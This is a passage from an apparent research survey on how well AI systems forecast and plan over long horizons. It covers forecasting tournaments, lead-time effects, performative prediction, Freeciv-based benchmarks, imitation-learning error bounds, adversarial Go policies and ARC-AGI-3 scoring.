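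Because the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters, Metaculus also compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would pass its professionals in about mid-2027.

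Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points because the weak bots made the combined forecast less accurate.

These results avoid some of the problems with ForecastBench, because the people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. But the questions resolve within about four months, so the tournaments can't show whether parity would hold over longer periods.

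### Accuracy by lead time

ForecastBench's design allows a direct test of accuracy at different lead times. For each dataset question, forecasters can give up to eight forecasts, for dates from seven days to ten years ahead. However, Karger and colleagues pooled the results for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days in their original comparison, and the parity claim is also based on pooled scores. The table shows when the superforecasters' forecasts of July 21, 2024 come due, next to those of an AI system that made its forecasts on May 10, 2026, the date in the name of Cassi's leading entry.

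| Lead time | Superforecasters' forecasts due | AI system's forecasts due |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | July 2024 | May 2026 |
| 30 days | August 2024 | June 2026 |
| 90 days | October 2024 | August 2026 |
| 180 days | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| 1 year | July 2025 | May 2027 |
| 3 years | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| 5 years | July 2029 | May 2031 |
| 10 years | July 2034 | May 2036 |

If Cassi's entry first forecast on that date, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts had come due when the institute announced parity in mid-July. The superforecasters' score probably covered forecasts up to a year ahead. The number of their scored dataset forecasts has grown from 422 in the original paper to 521, an increase of about as many as one more date would add. The difficulty adjustment therefore has to correct for differences in lead time as well as in questions, and any error in it could favour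 either side.

The AI system's ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2036, when hardly anyone is likely to be using that system. Researchers will then know how accurate it was over ten years, but not how accurate its successors are. The delay matters less for human forecasters because people's abilities change slowly.

The few studies that separate AI results by lead time show no clear pattern. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), the larger of two models that the researchers trained for the task scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones, where higher is better. GLM-5.3, which they used for comparison, scored 48.9 on short horizons and 57.4 on long ones. *FOReCAst* (2025) compared accuracy across different gaps between the end of a model's training data and the date of the event, which is in effect the lead time for a model that can't search for news.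 Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the gap grew, but some of the models were as old as GPT-2 and may have had little forecasting skill to begin with.

The evidence about people is clearer. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. This ability is called discrimination, and it is only one part of accuracy. Someone who said 60% for everything that later happened and 50% for everything that didn't would discriminate perfectly but have a mediocre Brier score.

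Even so, a fivefold difference in lead time is large, and it is evidence against the idea that forecasting skill stops mattering within a year. It doesn't show whether the superforecasters' advantage was growing or shrinking by day 300, which would require measuring the gap between the two groups at each lead time. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI systems. Such a figure would be easy to interpret, because it would show how far ahead a system can forecast before it becomes no more accurate than a regular forecaster at 60 days.

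### Forecasts over decades

Tournaments can't easily run for 25 years, but in 2023 Tetlock and his colleagues published scores for forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. Specialists and generalists had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that national borders would change within 5, 10 or 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even in the shorter forecasts. Accuracy also fell faster with lead time on borders.

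This suggests that how far ahead expertise helps depends heavily on the subject, and that for some subjects it helps well beyond the few months that tournaments cover. But nuclear weapons spread slowly, so a forecaster can do well by predicting "no change" for almost every country, and the specialists' advantage came from identifying the exceptions.

The study tested only people. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check this rigorously.

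### Models that know only the past

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a way to test long-range forecasting without waiting for the outcomes, by asking an AI model to forecast modern events it knows nothing about. For example, researchers could train a model only on text written before 1988, ask it which countries would have nuclear weapons by 2013, and score the answer the same day. They could also ask it the questions that Tetlock's specialists answered in 1988 and compare its forecasts with theirs, which were made without hindsight.

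Later knowledge can leak into such a test. A book from 1980 may carry an introduction from 2005, and a web page may show the wrong date. Similar problems have affected tests on questions from the recent past. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a claim that an AI system had beaten a human crowd on 177 such questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. Critics thought the system could plausibly have seen later information, partly because Google sometimes misdates articles. The system also won only after a statistical correction that nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts.

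Hindsight can affect the choice of questions as well. Someone writing questions for a model with a 1988 cut-off knows that the Soviet Union collapsed three years later and may ask about it more often than anyone would have at the time. The collapse also changed the answers to many other questions, so a hundred questions about the period amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests. Researchers could reduce both problems by using questions that people wrote at the time and by repeating the test with several cut-off dates.

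Even a fair test, using a model trained only on text from before 1988, might underestimate current AI. Far less usable text survives from that period than today's leading models are trained on, so the model would probably reason less well than they do. If it forecast well over 25 years, that would be strong evidence that AI can forecast that far ahead. A failure would be harder to interpret, unless models with more training data or later cut-offs failed in the same way.

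## What happens to forecasts when the rules change or the world responds?

A forecaster who is accurate a few months ahead may still fail over longer periods, because there is more time in which the process that produces the outcomes can change or people can respond to the forecast. Researchers have tested dozens of AI models on epidemics and price booms that ended abruptly. For cases where people respond to the forecast, they have a well-developed mathematical theory but few tests.

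### Growth that suddenly stops

Suppose the baker introduces a cinnamon bun and sells 10 in the first week, then 20, 40 and 80 in the next three. If sales kept doubling for eight more weeks, she would be selling 20,480 buns a week, more than her town could eat. The doubling has to stop, but she can't tell when from the first four weeks of sales.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 29 language models on series of this kind. They found that at longer lead times the more capable models, as ranked by an index of standard benchmarks, tended to give worse forecasts. Each model forecast a quantity by stating five levels. One of them, the p90, is a level that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities:

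CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "will the outcome be at most z?", and a lower total is better.

In the most controlled experiment, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. They gave the models 60 days of rising, unlabeled case numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and accuracy for these and other series. A correlation of +1 means that more capable models always did better, and −1 means that they always did worse.

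| Series | Lead time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a fall | 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

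The second row shows that a crash produces the effect only if the series had been growing faster than a straight line beforehand. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation data because they knew a break had occurred, so a forecaster who always expects booms to end would do well on them. The measles result is better evidence of what would happen in practice because it covers all 1,339 state seasons with usable data, including mild ones.

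Merrill and colleagues trace the effect to the top of the forecast range. More capable models recognise exponential growth more reliably and raise their p90 to match it, while their lowest quantile hardly moves. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that the baker will sell more than 50 buns in the twelfth week, with a p90 of 300, and a second gives 90%, with a p90 of 20,480. If she sells 60, the second forecaster has the better Brier score on the yes-or-no question, 0.01 against 0.09. But when sales fall below the p90, the penalty is a tenth of the difference, which is 24 buns for the first forecaster and 2,042 for the second.

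The correlation with capability showed the same reversal in the study, changing from −0.51 to +0.50 when the researchers turned forecasts from a simulated strategy game into yes-or-no forecasts. ForecastBench contains only yes-or-no questions, so it would not detect this failure.

How much the failure matters depends on the decision. On measles at 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold the researchers tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Most of their extra CRPS penalty must therefore come from case counts that few outbreaks reached. Their p90s were also better calibrated, although only 21% of outcomes fell below the average model's p90, when 90% should have. A health department that wants to know whether cases will pass 1,000 would probably do better with a more capable model, but one that orders hospital beds in proportion to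 the p90 could waste a lot of money.

To find out what makes the problem worse, the researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On simulated epidemics at 210 days, the smaller raw model had an average CRPS of about 3,100 after the researchers removed the most extreme cases. Post-training raised this to 1.1 million. For the larger model, it rose from 67,000 to 3.6 × 10¹⁶, although no simulated population exceeded a million people. On straight-line growth, all four versions scored between 5 and 8. The models had to continue a bare string of numbers, an odd task for an assistant, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

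Warning the models that the trend "may or may not continue" didn't help on COVID-19 and helped only slightly on hyperinflation. Naming the country and start date of each COVID-19 series changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but the models may have memorized the course of the pandemic. Saying only that the measles figures described a communicable disease changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. This remedy is more convincing because the description couldn't have identified the outbreak.

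Naming the episode made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, although models asked directly about the episodes recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but then wrote "But following the trend...". Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. More reasoning time barely changed three leading models' long-range measles results. No rebuttal seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but Opus 4.6 was the newest model tested, and stronger ones have come out since.

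Recent news can mislead models in a similar way. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 150 questions, with and without news articles. One model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a date in June, then changed its answer after reading about record highs. With news, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%. Each change amounts to seven questions out of 25, too few to show when news helps.

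### Forecasts that change the outcome

A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts, because drivers who see it may take another road. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) developed a theory of such "performative" predictions. They began with the common practice of retraining a model on the latest data whenever its accuracy falls. If people respond to the model, those data are partly affected by it, and the retrained model will change them again. They showed under what conditions this cycle settles down.

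Suppose a traffic service forecasts a delay of f minutes on a bridge. More drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast delay is longer, so the actual delay is 30 − 0.5f minutes. Each week the service "retrains" by forecasting the previous week's actual delay. The table compares this bridge with one where drivers respond more strongly and the delay is 30 − 1.2f minutes.

| Week | Forecast when delay = 30 − 0.5f | Forecast when delay = 30 − 1.2f |
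|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 19.9 | 17.7 |

On the first bridge, each forecast error is half the size of the previous one, and the forecasts settle at 20 minutes because a forecast of 20 produces a delay of 20. On the second, each error is 1.2 times the previous one, so the forecasts swing more and more widely. Because delays can't fall below zero, the service ends up alternating between forecasting a 30-minute delay, after which the bridge is clear, and forecasting no delay, after which it jams.

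The general result is that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The symbols describe how people respond and how the service measures its errors:

- θ is again the model's parameters, here just the forecast f, and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using them.
- ε is the sensitivity of D(θ), the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in θ. The theory measures the shift by how far one would have to move the data, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
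- γ measures how sharply the loss, the penalty for errors, curves upwards as θ moves away from its best value.
- β measures how much the slope of the loss with respect to θ can change when a data point moves by one unit.

With squared errors, γ and β both equal 2 in this example, so the threshold is 1. The first bridge is below it, with ε = 0.5, and the second is above it, with ε = 1.2. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also show that after k rounds, the distance from the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the original distance. The first bridge starts 5 minutes away, so after five rounds it is at most 5 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.16, minutes away.

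Retraining can fail even when an accurate forecast exists. On the second bridge, a forecast of about 13.6 minutes would come true. The service could find it by moving each new forecast only halfway from the previous forecast to the delay that followed, which would take it from 15 minutes to 13.5 and then to 13.65. With an accurate model of how drivers respond, the service could calculate the forecast directly.

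The theorem also depends on conditions that often don't hold. Retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if the loss isn't curved and smooth enough or the response is too strong, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out, and most modern neural networks don't have the required curvature. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same response, but drivers who have twice avoided an empty bridge may stop believing the forecast.

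*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting outside changes affect the data too. If outside causes have a weight of α and the response to the model has a weight of 1 − α, convergence requires only (1 − α)ε < γ/β. If half the drivers on the second bridge never saw the forecast, the effective sensitivity would be 0.6 and retraining would converge. But the stable point moves whenever outside conditions do, so a service could follow its drivers' habits perfectly and still be wrong each time roadworks began.

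A stable forecast may also be bad for the people it affects. If a bank judges a borrower risky and charges her a high interest rate, the extra cost makes her more likely to default, which would make the judgement look correct. A stable model is also not always the most accurate. In one of the theory's examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. The model with the lowest error exaggerates the bias, because this makes the coin more lopsided and easier to predict.

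Economists call an older form of this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may no longer hold when a government uses it to choose another, because people adjust their expectations. The baker might notice that she sells far more bread on her rare discount days. If she then discounted every Friday, customers would learn to wait for Friday, and a forecast based on her old records would overstate the gain.

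Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from COVID-19. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many, so every possible forecast is wrong. This happens because the government's response changes abruptly at 50%, whereas the delay on the bridge changes smoothly with the forecast.

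When a forecast might influence government policy, a forecaster can make separate predictions for each policy, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions can be correct whatever the government decides, as long as the forecast affects cases only through that decision. If it also frightens people into staying at home, it can still change the outcomes it predicts. Some COVID-19 forecasters instead looked only a short way ahead, before new policies could have much effect. This doesn't work for decisions that depend on outcomes years from now.

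Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules such as the Brier score generally fail to reward honesty here. Suppose the true chance of many cases without distancing is 50%, and the government will act only if it hears a figure above 60%. An honest forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 70% makes the government act, correctly forecasts few cases under distancing, and scores a perfect 0. Nobody can check the 70%, because the government acted and so nobody sees what would have happened without distancing. One solution is to make the forecaster's reward depend partly on how well things turn out for the decision-maker.

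### Ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* illustrates another weakness of conditional forecasts with a possible US law pausing the training of advanced AI. The company asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model answered 62% if such a law passed before the end of 2026 and 8% if it didn't, and gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing. Its ordinary forecast, which doesn't assume either outcome, should therefore be about 9%, the average of the two figures weighted by the chance of each outcome.

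Opus 5's probability of a disaster was almost eight times as high if Congress passed a pause. Its explanation was that Congress would probably pass such a law only after some great shock, which would cause both the law and the damage. These are conditional forecasts, which describe the worlds where a law passes, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of a pause. A legislator needs a causal forecast of what the law would change. The conditional forecast is written P(Y | X) and the causal one P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone brings X about and nothing else differs beforehand.

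FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its system to imagine advising someone who is about to choose, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The company says this works when one person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. The baker's lease meets all four conditions, but a vote in Congress does not, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed its own example. The company sells the product and offers no scored test of the method's causal forecasts.

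Astral Codex Ten describes another approach, in which an AI system makes conditional forecasts for every combination of the relevant background facts and compares cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts would give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but little work for a machine. No study has measured how well this works. According to the same article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before it was published and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

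Causal forecasts are hard to score because, as with the baker's lease, we can see only what followed the option that was chosen. In a computer game, researchers can go back and try both options.

### ForecastBench-Sim

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a forecasting test from Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. The game's own software plays every side. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and give forecasters a report of about 300 lines, with maps and a history of each civilisation's money, population, territory and other figures. The later turns stay hidden. Questions cover seven horizons (H1 to H7), spaced 30 turns apart from turn 90 to turn 270.

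The test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, from 11 game worlds. In a typical pair, one question is how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240, and the other is whether it will have more than 25. Extra questions about turn 60 itself check whether the models can read the reports. The nine models in the main comparison answered these almost perfectly.

The models' forecasts were much weaker. Their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions worsened from 0.205 at H1 to 0.287 at H5, then improved slightly to 0.264 at H7, the longest horizon. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the models' average at H7. On quantities, the average CRPS, scaled so that different quantities are comparable, worsened at every step, from 0.134 at H1 to 0.639 at H7. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score on yes-or-no questions, and o3 had the best on quantities.

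Accuracy also depended on whether a quantity could collapse. The number of technologies never falls, but in 91% of worlds a civilisation's treasury fell more than 40% from its peak. By H6 and H7, about half of treasury outcomes were below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts. Merrill and colleagues used the same worlds and found that the correlation between capability and accuracy on quantities fell from +0.67 at H1 to −0.42 at H7. At H7 it was −0.46 for treasuries and +0.22 for technologies. Of the six quantities, only treasuries had a correlation that was statistically significant on its own.

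To test causal forecasting, the researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the altered game run. In one trial they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. When the nine models were told about the change, all of their forecasts were closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. The gains were modest, between 0.013 and 0.062.

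Forecasts can get closer and still be poor. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a change and 0.165 with a placebo, an "if" clause that changed nothing. Its score worsened to 0.360 when the clause described a switch to a republic, and answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Because the placebo barely affected the score, the model was evidently responding to the change rather than to the word "if".

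### CivWorldBench

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test based on the same game. It has 475 worlds, each with three to ten civilisations, and stops each world at four points. Models must forecast quantities and events, work out hidden facts, such as which civilisation is most aggressive, and predict the effects of 11 kinds of change. For each change, the researchers run the unaltered game twice, the altered game once, and a placebo game with a trivial or irrelevant alteration.

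The overall score runs from 0, the level of simple reference methods, to 100, an estimated ceiling that allows for the game's randomness. Among the 11 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 29.5, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 27.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6 on a smaller sample.

Skill at ordinary forecasting didn't guarantee the other skills. GLM-5.3 was best at forecasting quantities but did no better than chance at ranking civilisations by their hidden traits. The models were especially poor at judging the size of an effect. Let d be the real effect of a change and d̂ the predicted one. The score is

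1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who always predicts "no effect" gets 0. In the main setting all 11 models scored below zero, and nine scored below −0.3. Most did better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they overreacted, and many changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real alteration.

Some of this failure came from missing information about the game. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol software tools, more room to reason, and a manual of the game's rules and typical patterns. Its overall score rose to 51.2, and its score for effect sizes rose from −0.60 to +0.13. This approach could help the baker only if someone could write a reliable manual of how her street works.

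Li and colleagues report that their overall score correlates with results on real-world forecasting tests at between 0.79 and 0.95, but each correlation is based on only four to six models. In three of four comparisons on the same models, a general index of AI ability correlated even more strongly with the real-world results. The agreement may therefore show mainly that more capable models do better on most tests.

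They also had models advise an AI agent playing the game. Advice from Opus 5 and Sol seemed to help the agent more than advice from Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 was better than both at ordinary forecasting. The differences were too uncertain to show which skills matter for decisions.

### What a game can show about societies

None of these tests shows whether people would do better. Merrill and colleagues had no human forecasters, and the "expert" in CivWorldBench is the AI model with the manual. In a pilot for ForecastBench-Sim, ten members of the public answered 24 questions about quantities in two worlds. Their pooled forecast scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over all the answer ranges (lower is better). The models answered a different set of questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with these. Ten people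 new to a complicated game are also a poor stand-in for superforecasters or people who have spent years running a business.

A game solves problems that real-world forecasting tests can't. Researchers can score a forecast for 210 turns ahead on the day it is made, observe hundreds of collapses, and change one fact while keeping everything else the same. They could also replay the same position many times to estimate how likely each outcome was, although ForecastBench-Sim scores each forecast against a single run. Poor results at H7 therefore show that models can fail at long-range forecasts even when they have all the evidence.

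The game's 210 turns cannot be converted into real years. Its civilisations follow fixed software, which CivWorldBench had to alter because several personality traits had little effect and wars rarely ended. A war or bankruptcy in the game can look like a regime change, but the rules that produced it stay the same. In a real society, people can invent new rules that are not listed anywhere in advance.

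The civilisations also never see the forecasts. Both games therefore test whether a model can predict the effects of an outside change, but not what happens when rivals read the prediction and act on it, as drivers do on the bridge. Researchers could test this by showing each forecast to the players before the next turn, preferably with people or adaptive AI systems controlling some civilisations.

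## How learned planners fare against opponents and in unfamiliar games

Opponents in a competitive game can react to every move, whereas no civilisation in the Freeciv tests reacted to a forecast. AI systems have beaten champions at games that take thousands of decisions, and in 2026 they began to master unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people usually need. Both results look like evidence that AI can plan over long horizons, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the systems choose their actions and how they practised.

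### Policies, search and written plans

A learned policy uses a neural network to turn an observation, such as the pieces on a board, directly into a probability for each available action. This is fast because nearly all the computation took place during training. But a policy may respond badly to a situation unlike those in its training. The baker follows a policy when she sets Monday's prices based on what has usually worked on Mondays.

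A planner that searches also needs a model of what each action leads to. Programmers can supply the rules of chess, but in other settings a network has to learn to predict the consequences. The planner then compares sequences of future actions. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues note in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that N decisions with K options each produce K^N sequences. With 30 options per move, looking six moves ahead produces 729 million sequences, but considering only the three most promising options at each move leaves 729. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, narrows its search in a similar way. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning in the positions where the search stops.

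Search fails when the model or these estimates are wrong, and it tends to favour plans that the errors make look better than they are. If the baker compares ten equally good plans, and the random errors in her profit estimates have a standard deviation of £1,000, the plan that looks best will on average look about £1,500 better than it is.

A language model can instead write a plan, act on it, read the result and revise it. It reads the goal and history in words, so nobody has to list the possible actions or program the rules. But it may write a plausible plan without working out the consequences, forget what it learned earlier, or stick to a failing plan, as the agents in the six-day research test did.

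Developers often combine these methods. In *Schema* (2026), an agent works out the rules of an unfamiliar game by writing a program that represents them. It can try out moves in the program before making them in the game. People also mix habit with search. In one model that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, a person thinks a few steps ahead and then relies on habit to judge the resulting situation. Experiments also suggest that people drop unpromising branches early, which saves effort but could lead the baker to reject a good lease because its first year looks bad.

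### How errors accumulate

A planner that makes many decisions in a row has to be extremely reliable if its mistakes are permanent. If each step carries a probability p of an unrecoverable mistake, the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − p)^n

The table shows this chance for a planner that makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and how it changes if the planner can repair most of its mistakes.

| Steps | Repairs none | Repairs 90% | Repairs 99% |
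|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 20,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but one mistake often leads to another. A system that learned by copying an expert was trained only on situations the expert faced. Its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another.

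Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Let J be the expected total cost over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Let π* be the expert, π the learner, and ε the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert would meet. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The T² comes from the learner having T chances to make its first mistake, which can then spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.1%, the extra loss can reach 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200.

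Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert says what he would have done in the situations it got into, and the learner trains on those answers before trying again. After enough rounds, and leaving out a term that doesn't grow with T, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 2, the extra loss is at most 0.2 over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200. In a kart-racing game, a program that only copied a person's driving kept falling off the track however much driving it copied. One that trained on corrections stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

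The improvement depends on both the training and the environment. If one wrong action can ruin every later step, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

### Does the training signal fade with the horizon?

Barak and Edelman argue that long horizons also make planners hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with H, and so does the signal to learn from. An untrained system with a 10% chance of a dead end at each step would reach a reward 100 steps away about once in 38,000 attempts, and one 200 steps away about once in 1.4 billion.

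The exponential decline follows from these assumptions, which developers can change. A learner that starts with a 1% chance of hitting a dead end at each step reaches a reward 100 steps away in 37% of attempts, so it helps to train it to copy people first. Language models have a similar head start from training on human text. Developers can also reward progress along the way or have a system play against copies of itself. In self-play, the system wins about half its games however badly it plays, so wins never become rare.

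Feedback can be frequent but still noisy. Suppose one opening move wins 51% of games and another wins 50%. A learner that sees only who won needs about 20,000 games with each move before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If a game takes 45 minutes, comparing the two moves would take more than three years of continuous play.

Three well-known systems show how far developers had got by 2022:

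| System and game | Main result | Decisions per game | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | Beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 | About 20,000 | About 45,000 years of play against itself |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players in 2019 | Thousands | 971,000 recorded human games, then 44 days of play within a league of AI players |
| Cicero, Diplomacy | Top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 | Tens of turns, with negotiation | Records of about 125,000 human games, plus play against itself |

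OpenAI Five also won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It made about 20,000 decisions a game, so it lost about once every 3.5 million decisions. It must have recovered from nearly all its mistakes or faced opponents too weak to exploit them. The match against the champions used only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

OpenAI shortened the effective horizon by rewarding its system for intermediate gains such as gold and destroyed towers. In 2018, it described settings that halved the weight of a future reward for every five minutes of delay. At the start of a 45-minute game, winning would count for about one five-hundredth as much as an immediate reward of the same size. OpenAI Five is weak evidence against Barak and Edelman because much of its strategy, though it took 45 minutes to win a game, could have developed from short-term measures of progress.

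DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II well from recordings of human games. DeepMind then trained it with a main reward based on the final result and smaller rewards for following human strategies. DeepMind didn't discount the main reward for delay, although a game takes thousands of actions. A long chain of actions doesn't prevent learning if the system starts from competent play and can practise enough.

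Later results from training support the same conclusion. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering, can automate tasks in any field where the underlying model knows enough and its answers can be checked exactly. Programming often meets both conditions, since tests can check thousands of lines of code in minutes. The number of steps in a task has therefore been less of an obstacle than Barak and Edelman expected. The wait for a trustworthy result is still a problem, and that part of their argument matters most for the baker's lease.

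### Opponents who look for weaknesses

A system's average results can hide a weakness that an opponent can find and exploit repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

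The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't react until it can no longer save the ring. More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the method to win 14 of 15 games without computer help.

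Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trap, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers trained specifically against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations of the same trap.

KataGo could not learn from its defeats during a match, whereas a professional who lost to such a trick would probably avoid it in the next game. The attacker could also practise against a fixed copy as many times as needed. An AI system setting prices for thousands of bakeries could face the same problem if a competitor could experiment with it cheaply. A fixed system's strength against ordinary rivals would then be a poor guide to its results after rivals had studied it for a year.

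Full-length strategy games might test such long contests, but there is little evidence about how language models perform in them. In *Vox Deorum*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two openly available language models to set the strategy in 2,327 complete games of Civilization V while conventional software moved the units. The models were competitive with an improved version of the game's own computer player. Giving the language model the long-term decisions reverses the arrangement that Barak and Edelman recommend. No language model seems to have played a full game of this kind against human experts in 2026.

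### Learning unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

Practice on the same game explains much of the success of systems like AlphaStar. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, removes that advantage by using new games. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

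The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. If people need 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. Only actions in the game count, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between moves. The score for a game is an average in which level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, and a system that finishes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The overall score is the average across games.

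The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public who played games they had never seen. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among players who completed it, taking the higher of the two middle values when the number of players is even. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's action count, which let one lucky run set the standard.

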